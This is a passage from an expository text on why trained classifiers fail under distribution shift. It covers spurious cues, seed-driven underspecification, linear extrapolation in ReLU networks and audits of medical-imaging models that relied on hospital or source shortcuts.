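$$1 - 2\sqrt{\rho} \;\leq\; w_{\mathrm{sp}} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

In the sign example, $\rho$ is 0.2, and the actual value of 0.67 lies between the bounds of 0.11 and 4. The lower bound is informative only when $\rho$ is below 0.25; when $\rho$ is 0.01, the weight must be at least 0.8. The theorem assumes that larger datasets need larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on two image datasets and suspect the reason is that larger samples contain more rare, hard examples, but they do not prove it.

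### How reliance on a cue depends on training time

Even when the geometry is harmless, training may stop too soon. Suppose that all signs are equally clean, so $x$ and $c$ are both ±1, and the tint agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the images. The maximum-margin classifier now ignores the tint altogether. Gradient descent gets there extremely slowly. If training starts from zero with the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic one, and takes very small steps, the weights after training time $t$ are given by

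$$a + b = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad a - b = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t)$$

For $p = 0.9$, the weight on the tint is 46% of the weight on the digits at $t = 10$, 26% at $t = 100$ and 17% at $t = 1{,}000$. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ it is still 8%.

In the first steps all examples push about equally hard, so the weights absorb the correlation in the data. By the time that the minority examples could correct this, the gradients have faded. Nagarajan and colleagues call it a statistical skew. They prove that, without a geometric skew, the cue's share of the output shrinks no faster than in proportion to $1/\ln t$, and that it is larger the stronger the correlation:

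$$\frac{k_1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \;\leq\; q(t) \;\leq\; \frac{k_2}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $q(t)$ is the false cue's contribution to the output divided by the genuine features' contribution, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are positive constants, and the bounds hold for large $t$.

In this example, a false tint of the usual strength does not cause an error, because the digits outweigh it. To reverse the answer, the tint must be about 3.8 times as strong as in training at $t = 100$, and 5.8 times as strong at $t = 1{,}000$. Held-out accuracy is 100% at both times, so a team that decides when to stop training based on that score unknowingly chooses how strong a false tint its classifier tolerates.

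Training time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so it depends on ordinary settings such as batch size. With a fixed number of passes through the data, a tenfold larger batch means a tenth of the steps. If the learning rate stays the same, $t$ falls from 1,000 to 100, and the relative weight of the tint rises from 17% to 26%. Weight decay removed an accidental effect in the sensor example, but here it also does harm, by making the reliance on a false cue permanent. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$ on the weights, the tint's relative weight settles at 19% for $\lambda = 0.001$, 27% for 0.01 and 43% for 0.1, however long training continues.

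The theorems cover only linear classifiers, so Nagarajan and colleagues tested the ideas on real networks. To isolate the statistical skew, they built a control dataset in which a false cue matched the label in half the images. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies add no new points, so the geometry stayed the same. The duplication made two networks more vulnerable to changes in the cue: a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, trained on small photographs. Near-identical images therefore cause a second problem besides inflating test scores. If one camera supplied longer tracks of each sign than another, its quirks would have more influence on training.

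Other experiments tested image features that had no correlation with the class. In one, every training image contained a line in one colour channel. Brightening the line at test time, to imitate a camera glitch, lowered a ResNet's accuracy by at least 27%. In another, most training photographs of cats and dogs were bluish and a few were greenish. Making all the test images greenish lowered accuracy by at least 20%. Nagarajan and colleagues offer geometric explanations for both results, but they extend these to deep networks only by analogy, and they expect many other mechanisms in practice.

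### Straight lines and false confidence

These inputs were all fairly close to the training data. Far from the data, the output of a finite ReLU network along any ray from the origin eventually becomes a straight line. Inputs along such a ray have the form $tr$, where $r$ is a fixed direction and $t$ grows. A unit in the first layer computes $\max(0,\, t(w \cdot r) + b)$. The expression inside changes sign at most once, so beyond some distance the unit is either always zero or a straight line in $t$. The second layer then receives straight lines, so the same argument applies to it and to each later layer. Because the network has finitely many units, there is a last bend, and the output is a straight line beyond it.

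In regression, linear extrapolation causes a systematic error wherever the true function is curved. Suppose a network has learned braking distances at speeds up to 30 m/s. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², the distance is $v^2/10$, which is 90 metres at 30 m/s. If the network continues in a straight line from there at the same slope, it will predict 180 metres at 45 m/s, where the true distance is 202.5 metres.

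For a classifier, straight lines turn into confidence. Take two classes whose raw scores, far out along one direction, are $z_A = 0.3t + 1$ and $z_B = 0.1t + 2$. The softmax gives class A the probability

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.2t - 1)}}$$

This is 50% at $t = 5$, 73% at $t = 10$ and 99.99% at $t = 50$. The input has moved further from everything in the training set without becoming more like class A. The same happens along any direction in which one score has a steeper slope than all the others, which is nearly every direction in practice. A monitor that accepts the network's output whenever its top probability is high would accept its output on such inputs.

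Weight decay and early stopping keep the scores smaller, which delays the effect but doesn't prevent it. Halving both scores in the example moves the 99.99% point from $t = 50$ to $t = 95$. Longer training on separable data has the opposite effect, because the weights keep growing after the network classifies every training example correctly.

The straight-line result holds for every finite ReLU network, whatever its depth and training method. It also holds when the network uses convolution, max pooling or batch normalisation with fixed constants. How much it matters depends on how large the inputs can get. With the normalisation constants from the earlier camera example, a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, an 8-bit pixel always lies between −2 and 2.25, so an image may never leave the region where the network's output still bends. Ranges, speeds and other physical readings have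 looser limits, and a mix-up between metres and millimetres can multiply an input by 1,000.

Many newer networks fall outside the result. Transformers usually rescale their internal values to a fixed spread just before the output layer (layer normalisation), so their scores stay bounded and their confidence levels off, though possibly at a high value. The activation function also affects the output far from the data. In the image experiments of Teney and colleagues, some of the tuned activation functions were wavelets, short waves that die out on both sides, and networks using them classified test images as well as ReLU networks did. For large positive inputs, a ReLU grows without limit while a wavelet fades to zero, so the two kinds of network can agree on the test images and still give very different answers far away from them.

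## Retraining experiments: equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

One can work out by hand how each training choice changes the two-sensor speed estimator's output after a sensor fails, but not for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead retrain the network with one choice changed, such as the random seed, and the rest of the pipeline fixed. They check that the old and new networks score about equally on the held-out test, then compare them on a stress test, for example on images from a type of camera absent from the training set. If the networks differ there by more than chance would explain, the changed choice is responsible.

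A retraining experiment can show that a training choice changed a component's outputs under new conditions. It involves no traffic or patients, so we cannot tell from it whether the changed outputs would hurt anyone.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to models for image classification, medical imaging, language and hospital records. Most of the group worked at Google. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the final version in 2022, and later retraining studies use the paper's vocabulary.

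### Underspecification and structural conflict

The definition starts from the risk of a predictor $f$, which is its expected loss on data from the training distribution $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Among all the functions $\mathcal{F}$ that the architecture can represent, some have a risk so close to the minimum that nobody would care about the difference. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference that a team regards as negligible, this set is

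$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \leq \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon\}$$

A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. This is harmless if they all behave alike in use. If they don't, the held-out test cannot distinguish them, just as it could not distinguish the two-sensor models. The set may well contain a predictor that is safe on the road, but nothing in the pipeline selects for it.

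Networks can also fail outside the training distribution because of a structural conflict, in which the best predictor on the training distribution has to use a misleading cue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A doctor may have known things about the patient that the photograph does not show. If so, the ink carries information that the skin alone does not, and a network that ignores it will score worse on the held-out test, so the team needs different data. In an underspecified pipeline, a network that ignores the cue scores just as well, so the team can require such a network without losing accuracy.

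Retraining helps to distinguish a structural conflict from underspecification. A structural conflict should push every network from the same pipeline towards the same defect, whereas underspecification lets them fail to different degrees. However, a shortcut shared by all the retrained networks does not prove a structural conflict, because the inductive bias may be the cause instead of the data. In the earlier example of muddy speed-limit signs, the digits determined the label perfectly, so there was no structural conflict, yet the maximum-margin classifier used the tint whatever its starting weights.

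A spread in stress-test scores could also be noise, so D'Amour and colleagues make three checks. First, they compare the spread with the one on the held-out test, or with the gap between different architectures. Second, they test whether held-out scores predict stress-test scores, usually with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. If the network with the best held-out score also did best on the stress test, a team could pick that one. Third, they look for systematic differences between the networks, for example by testing whether the spread is larger than it would be if errors were scattered at random among them.

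### An epidemic, random features and 1,000 genomic predictors

Underspecification does not require a neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, a population of $N$ people consists of $S$ susceptible, $I$ infected and $R$ recovered people, and

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{I}{N} S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{I}{N} S - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts reveal this rate but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

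Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.25 a day. A disease with an infectious period of $D = 1$ day and a transmission rate of $\beta = 1.25$ a day fits, and so does one with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.35$. In this model, the share of the population infected at the peak is $1 - (1 + \ln R_0)/R_0$, where $R_0 = \beta D$, which is about 2% for the first disease and 36% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to the early part of a simulated epidemic, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ in gradient descent, and two forecasts that fitted the same data could have peaks orders of magnitude apart. The model was correct, since it had generated the data. Epidemiologists address this by using outside measurements, such as how long patients carry the virus.

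Their second example is a network with one hidden layer, $f_W(x) = \theta^{\top}\sigma(Wx)$. The first-layer weights $W$ keep their random initial values, and only $\theta$ is trained. With more hidden units than training examples, many values of $\theta$ fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest. D'Amour and colleagues derive what happens as the network and the dataset grow without limit. Two random draws of $W$ give the same error on the training distribution, but the two functions are nearly as different as functions with that error can be. For a given draw, some small constant shift of the inputs also roughly triples that network's error but barely affects a network with another draw. They choose the shift to hurt one particular network, so the result establishes that every such network has a weak direction, but not how often a new camera or a new road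 would shift the inputs in that direction.

The third example is a polygenic risk score, which adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Some variants nearly always occur together, so analysts usually sort them into clusters and keep one representative of each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of the pressure inside the eye that differed only in which representatives they used, and trained them on mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. The predictors performed about equally on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20). The predictor that used the standard selection rule of PLINK, a popular genetics program, was slightly better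 than the others on British data but no better on the other group.

The genomic predictors are linear and their differences come from a preprocessing step, so they are a close real-world analogue of the two sensors that always agreed.

### Image classifiers that differ only in the seed

For deep networks nobody can list the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled a few by retraining. They trained ResNet-50, a common network, on ImageNet 50 times with different seeds. They also fine-tuned Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network already trained on 300 million images, on ImageNet 30 times, varying the seed and the distribution of the initial weights in the fine-tuning stage.

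One stress test, ImageNet-C, adds artificial damage to the held-out images. Another, ObjectNet, uses images of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation across networks in percentage points. The ImageNet-C results are for the highest level of damage.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
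| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the spread in accuracy among the ResNets is more than 20 times the spread on the held-out test. Most of these networks would be useless on such images, so BiT's result on the contrast test is more instructive. The standard deviation there is 1.9 points, so if the spread is roughly bell-shaped, the best and worst of 30 networks would typically be almost 8 points apart. Held-out accuracy did not usefully predict which networks would do better, since its correlation with stress-test accuracy had a confidence interval that included zero for every kind of damage shown here.

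The ResNets differ more on ObjectNet than the small spread in accuracy suggests. Two ResNets gave different answers for 16% of the ImageNet images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. Some of the ObjectNet disagreements are between two wrong answers, since the networks were right on only about a quarter of those images. A permutation test compared the spread in accuracy with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the networks. For the ResNets, it gave $p = 0.002$ on ObjectNet and $p = 0.203$ on ImageNet, so the differences in accuracy on ObjectNet are probably not due to chance, though those on ImageNet easily could be.

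Other work supports the first half of that reading. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, report a finding by Jordan (2023) that seeds which did better on one test set did no better on average on a second, with a correlation of 3.1%. When one seed beats others on a held-out test, the difference is therefore mostly due to which images the test happens to contain.

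### Eyes, skin and kidneys

D'Amour and colleagues also retrained models designed for hospitals, including one that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. They made ten versions that differed only in the random initial weights at the fine-tuning stage, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The AUC, the chance that a model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one, varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test. Some extra variation was expected because there were only 287 pictures from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test that allowed for this still gave $p = 0.007$. Relative to the true frequency of disease, the risks predicted by two of the ten models were nearly identical on all four familiar cameras but clearly different on the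 new one. A clinic that used the predicted risk to decide whom to refer would have treated patients differently depending on the random initial weights.

The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten versions of a skin-condition classifier varied more within some skin types than overall. D'Amour and colleagues, who call these results exploratory, tested four skin types. Sampling noise could explain the variation for three of them, and the $p$-value for the fourth was 0.03. Four independent tests would produce at least one $p$-value that low about 11% of the time by chance.

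Their study of kidney patients comes closest to showing why the networks differ. The model predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead, from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It receives blood test results, the time of each test, and which tests doctors ordered together. Hospitals take most routine samples in the morning, so a sample at another hour can indicate that a doctor was already worried. That association would not hold at a hospital with a different timetable.

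The group trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent network (a network that reads a record step by step). All had similar held-out scores, between 34.59 and 36.61 on the study's measure. The group then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that are not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance dropped and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed each changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

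In a preliminary experiment, a version of the model trained without timestamps performed equally well on held-out data. The model therefore did not need the time of day to perform this well, which rules out a structural conflict for that cue. The hospital could have had a model that ignored the time of day and was equally accurate on the test set, but it would have had to specify that requirement.

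### Initial weights and the order of the data

Changing a seed usually changes both the initial weights and the order of the data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted all the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to have an opening partner before it. The training data contained no strings like ")(", which pass the first rule but fail the second.

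All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. On 1,000 strings that the counting rule labels "true" and the nesting rule labels "false", 66 networks answered "true" every time and 28 answered "false" at least 90% of the time. The others fell in between. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found that, among networks with identical hyperparameters, changing either the initial weights or the order of the data alone often changed accuracy on these strings by 10 percentage points or more, and by more than 90 in the most extreme cases. The two sources of randomness mattered about equally.

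The advantage of this experiment over those using photographs is that the researchers know exactly which competing rules fit the data. It is less realistic, though, because the networks had at most 153,000 weights and the designers deliberately made the data ambiguous.

A much larger model shows the same pattern with ordinary data. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recogniser with a two-billion-parameter language model to 460 hours of audiobooks, six times with different random seeds. On held-out audiobooks, the six versions had word error rates (roughly the share of words a system gets wrong) within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, the rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest.

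Every version started from identical weights, so the seed could affect the results only through the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When Ginjala and colleagues repeated four of the runs without dropout, the spread in their main measure, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups, was still 78% as large. Data order, which engineers rarely think of as a design decision, is the most likely remaining cause, though they did not control small rounding differences between runs on the same hardware.

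Seeds can also affect local robustness, a property that safety engineers want to prove. A network is locally robust on an image if no change of up to $\varepsilon$ in each pixel can alter its answer. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ran a verification program on 100 images for each. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across the networks. The share of images for which the program could prove robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

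This contrast arises partly because Le and Cao stopped each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which keeps the accuracies close together and lets the length of training vary. Their second dataset, images of Mars with and without frost, gives weaker support. At most values of $\varepsilon$ the standard deviation was about 5 to 6 points, and the percentage of heads in 100 independent coin tosses has a standard deviation of 5 points. The MNIST spread is far too large to be explained by this kind of chance variation. But it was measured on tiny changes to familiar images, so it supports a claim about robustness near the training data, not about new conditions.

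### When the architecture makes the difference

In all these experiments the architecture left a question open, and chance settled it. A designer can close some of those questions in advance. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, compared an ordinary network with an equivariant one, meaning that a rotation of the input always rotates the output in the same way. If $F(x, a)$ is the predicted next state after action $a$ in state $x$, and $g$ is a rotation, then

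$$F(g \cdot x,\; g \cdot a) = \rho(g)\, F(x, a)$$

where $\rho(g)$ rotates the prediction. If $y$ is the true next state and the world has the same symmetry, the true next state after rotating everything is $\rho(g)y$. The prediction error becomes

$$\|\rho(g)F(x,a) - \rho(g)y\| = \|F(x,a) - y\|$$

because rotating a vector does not change its length. The error is the same in every orientation, including orientations that never occurred in training, and no setting of the weights can change that.

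Wang tested this on 1,240 recorded movements of real robot arms, which mostly pointed downwards. On familiar orientations, the two networks had similar errors (0.003 for the equivariant one and 0.004 for the other, on a scale where 1 means no better than predicting that nothing moves). When Wang rotated the test data in all directions, the equivariant network's error stayed the same and the ordinary network's error rose by a factor of 11.4. These are medians over five seeds. In a simulated pushing task, the ordinary network's error rose by a factor of between 9.8 and 15.2, depending on the seed, while the equivariant network's factor was 1.00 for all five seeds.

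The factor of 1.00 follows from the formula, so measuring it mainly confirms that the program contains no mistakes. The main finding is that the ordinary network's error grew by a factor of 11.4, but it started very small and reached only about 0.05, which is still much better than predicting no movement. Equivariance also does not make a network accurate. In one three-dimensional task, the equivariant network's error was 0.43 in every direction. Wang ran the experiments on a laptop and is the only author, so independent replication would be valuable.

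The guarantee also depends on the assumption that the real system has the symmetry built into the network. An arm's geometry is the same in every orientation, but gravity pulls in only one direction, so a network that predicts how an arm swings a heavy load should not treat all directions alike. Building in a false symmetry is the same error as mirroring an image of a "no left turn" sign and keeping its label.

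The rest of the system has to respect the symmetry too. In 48 simulated pushing tasks, rotating the whole task left the equivariant network's final error unchanged if the planner, which chooses the actions, was also equivariant. With the ordinary network, the error rose by 3.7 degrees on average. When Wang substituted a planner that treated some directions differently, the equivariant network's final error changed by as much as 34 degrees in individual tasks, although the average change was close to zero.

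### Hyperparameters and what tuning selects

Seeds are convenient for experiments because engineers have no reason to prefer one over another, whereas they choose hyperparameters deliberately, usually by tuning them for held-out accuracy.

In the bracket experiment, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues varied weight decay, the number of layers and the number of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that let it compare positions). The number of heads had no detectable effect on which rule the networks followed, but weight decay and depth had large effects. Weight decay made networks with one or three layers more likely to count, but made networks with two layers more likely to follow the nesting rule. An engineer may therefore be unable to predict which rule a network will follow, even if weight decay does favour simple rules.

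Without weight decay, 18 of the 30 single-layer networks followed a third rule on the unfamiliar strings: they answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one. All single-layer networks with weight decay counted instead. The 18 networks can't have relied on the third rule for familiar strings, since it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early training, and that later training suppresses it only on data like the training data. If so, a network can contain a crude rule that has no effect on any held-out score but determines its answers when the kind of input changes.

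Training for longer does not reliably reduce the spread between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues trained their speech recogniser for three passes through the data instead of one, error on held-out audiobooks stayed the same and the seed spread in their main measure grew by a factor of 1.2. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracked a model across the checkpoints saved during training. On familiar data, its perplexity (a measure of how little probability it gives to the correct answers) fell as its accuracy score rose, with a correlation of −0.94. On unfamiliar data, the model did not show the same progress, and the checkpoint with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities. A team that stops training at the lowest held-out loss may therefore pick a checkpoint that performs poorly in new conditions.

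Data augmentation can help if it covers the changes the network will meet in use. When Wang added rotated copies to the ordinary network's training data, the network's error on new orientations was only 1.06 to 1.46 times its error on familiar ones. However, this method requires the team to know in advance that rotations will matter.

Whether the seed or a design choice matters more can depend on the behaviour being measured. Ginjala and colleagues also varied how strongly the recogniser compresses sound before passing it to the language model. In a set of nine runs, the seed explained 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8%. For the gaps between age groups and between men and women, however, compression explained about 90% and the seed less than 10%. Neither this study nor the bracket experiment varied the learning rate, so they don't show how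 it affects behaviour when the held-out score is fixed.

When the two scores are almost unrelated, tuning on familiar data can achieve little on other data, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a team picks whichever of the 1,000 genomic predictors scores best on British participants. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is about 3.2 standard deviations above average. A rank correlation of 0.135 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.14, so on the other population the chosen predictor would be only $0.14 \times 3.2 \approx 0.45$ standard deviations above average. Selecting by score on that population could have gained the full 3.2.

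Seed variation also makes it harder to tell whether one pipeline is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, consider programs that outline tumours or organs in medical scans. The usual score measures how well the outline overlaps a reference outline, from 0 to 1. For a comparison of programs A and B on $n$ scans, they add the seed variation $\delta$ to the standard error:

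$$SE^2 = \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2 s_A s_B r}{n} + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ describe how much each program's score varies from scan to scan, and $r$ is the correlation between the two scores. Collecting more scans shrinks only the first term. With their values of 0.197 for $s_A$ and $s_B$, 0.67 for $r$ and 0.01 for $\delta$, the standard error is 0.021 with 100 scans and 0.014 with 10,000, and it cannot fall below 0.014. An improvement of 0.01 between two single training runs would therefore mean very little, however large the test set.

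The value of 0.01 comes from earlier studies in which standard deviations ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. Their test sets had between 16 and 188 cases, so some of that variation may reflect the small samples. Sanchez and colleagues expect less overall variation on larger test sets, although variation within subgroups of patients could remain substantial.

### Does a better test score predict better behaviour elsewhere?

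Important evidence seems to contradict this. If one plots many image classifiers' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often fall close to a straight line. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes this pattern, called accuracy on the line, and notes that it lets one predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from its ordinary test score. On this view, a team can make a network more robust just by making it more accurate.

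The ImageNet experiments of D'Amour and colleagues fit both findings. BiT scores 10.3 points higher than ResNet-50 on the held-out test and 35.8 points higher on pixelated images, or about 3.5 points for each held-out point. At that ratio, the ResNets' held-out spread of 0.11 points would correspond to a spread of about 0.4 points on pixelated images, but the actual spread is 2.4 points. The model with higher held-out accuracy was much better on pixelated images, but among ResNets with nearly equal held-out accuracy, that score was almost useless for predicting accuracy on those images.

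Held-out accuracy can predict accuracy on shifted data well across a wide range of models but poorly among models with similar scores, because the strength of a correlation depends on the range of models compared. Suppose that accuracy on shifted data equals held-out accuracy minus 20 points, plus a random deviation with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' held-out accuracies are spread evenly from 50% to 90%, held-out accuracy explains 97% of the variation in shifted accuracy. If they all lie between 89% and 90%, it explains only 2%, even though the deviations are the same size. A safety team choosing between its last few candidates is working within a narrow range like this, whereas a survey of published models is more like the first case.

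Some results do not follow the line. The bracket networks all had nearly perfect held-out accuracy, but their scores covered almost the whole range on strings for which the rules give different answers. In the speech experiment, the seed that did best on familiar data did worst on unfamiliar data, although six runs are too few to establish a negative relationship in general. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the average performance of methods that detect unfamiliar inputs rose with the classifier's held-out accuracy up to the level of a standard ResNet-50 and then fell. The line holds only for certain shifts and collections of models, so an engineer has to check that it holds for the shift in question.

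### Do scale and pretraining reduce the spread?

Larger models with more pretraining usually do better under shift, but the spread between seeds does not consistently shrink. In the ImageNet table, BiT has a smaller spread than ResNet-50 on pixelated images and a larger one on contrast and ObjectNet. Two BiT networks disagree on 25% of the ObjectNet images, half as often as two ResNets, partly because BiT is more accurate.

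Ginjala and colleagues repeated their experiment with a model four times as large, and the gap between the best and worst runs on Common Voice shrank from 8.57 to 2.66 points. But they used only three seeds, and using fewer runs tends to shrink the gap. If the results are normally distributed, the best and worst of three runs of the smaller model would typically have been about 5.7 points apart, so the larger size may have halved the gap but did not eliminate it.

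More data had mixed effects in the same study. Increasing clean speech from 100 to 460 hours made the spread across seeds about 1.4 times as large. But when 960 hours of more varied speech replaced the 460 hours of clean speech, the seed's influence on the fairness measures fell below that of compression in most comparisons. Variety may matter more than volume, but a direct test of this was inconclusive.

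All 30 BiT networks started from the same pretrained weights, so the experiment did not measure how much they would have differed with another pretraining run. To examine this, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model, five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each result 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 networks scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main held-out test. Their scores varied much more on stress tests with spelling errors, negations or misleadingly similar sentences, and on many of these tests the differences between pretraining runs were still visible after fine-tuning.

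Many teams fine-tune a public model. If they retrain only the last stage with different seeds, they will underestimate how much their component's behaviour depends on chance, because all their versions share one pretraining run. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to an individual trained network, not to its architecture or learning algorithm. A supplier who retrains a component or replaces its pretrained weights therefore has to repeat the stress tests, even if the held-out score has not changed.

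## Audits of trained models that relied on the wrong cue

A hospital that buys a diagnostic program or a carmaker that buys a pedestrian detector usually gets only the finished model, without the pipeline needed to retrain it. The buyer can still audit the model by comparing its outputs under two conditions and inferring which cue in the input made the difference. An auditor can test the model at a new site, where many things change at once, or alter one feature of an input and keep everything else the same.

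Psychologists use the same method on animals. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. The ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint, which the rats had been using to navigate.

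### Shortcuts and their four sources

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on held-out data from the same source, which is overfitting. Among the rules that pass both tests, some also work under changed conditions, as the designers intended. The rest are shortcuts, which the held-out test can't detect.

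In one illustrative example, a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape fits these images, but so does a rule based on position, or one that counts white pixels, because the moons are smaller. A standard fully connected network learned the positions. It did well on held-out images, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

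Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to four sources: architecture, data, loss and optimisation. The architecture can rule out a shortcut, as a convolutional network could not have used position in the stars-and-moons task. The data can create opportunities for shortcuts, for instance when nearly all the cows in a collection stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues find that adding more data rarely removes such opportunities. Cross-entropy loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor (the fading gradients behind the statistical skew described earlier have a similar effect). In optimisation, large learning rates favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small ones make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise. The interactions between architecture and training method are poorly understood, according to Geirhos and colleagues.

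A shortcut found in an audit can result from the model's architecture as well as its data, though people may blame the data alone because they can see the cue there. The same images of stars and moons would not have led to a shortcut with a different architecture.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a convolutional network to detect pneumonia, using images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from those two sites and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

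The held-out score was misleading even for the two original sites. On Mount Sinai images alone the same network scored 0.805, and on NIH images alone 0.733. It gained the rest by telling the sites apart, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label and only 1.2% of the NIH images did. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If $a$ is the share of the pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ is the share of the other images that do, then

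$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

In the test set, $a$ is about 0.92 and $b$ about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this check and measured 0.861.

The unstated assumption was that a hospital's identity would keep predicting disease as it did in the training data. Part of the difference between the sites came from labelling, since Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Another part came from workflow, since most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The held-out test could not reveal any of this because it mixed the same two sites in the same way. The assumption failed at Indiana, where all the patients were outpatients and the model had no contrast between hospitals to use.

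With the threshold set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases at each site, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the other images in the held-out test and 77% in Indiana. Its AUC in Indiana was still the highest of the three networks in the study. The two trained on a single site scored 0.756 (Mount Sinai) and 0.725 (NIH), although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the confidence intervals overlapped. So there is no sign that pooling the data made the network worse at a new hospital, but it did make the held-out score useless for predicting performance there.

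Imaging conditions can also vary within a single hospital. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8% in the emergency department), so a model could use the department as a cue for pneumonia.

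### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such systems using the published methods. They took 408 positive images from a collection of figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and more than 112,000 negative images from the NIH, so every systematic difference between the two collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The assumption was that sick and healthy patients had gone through the same scanners and image processing. Testing on held-out images could not reveal the problem because those images came from the same two collections.

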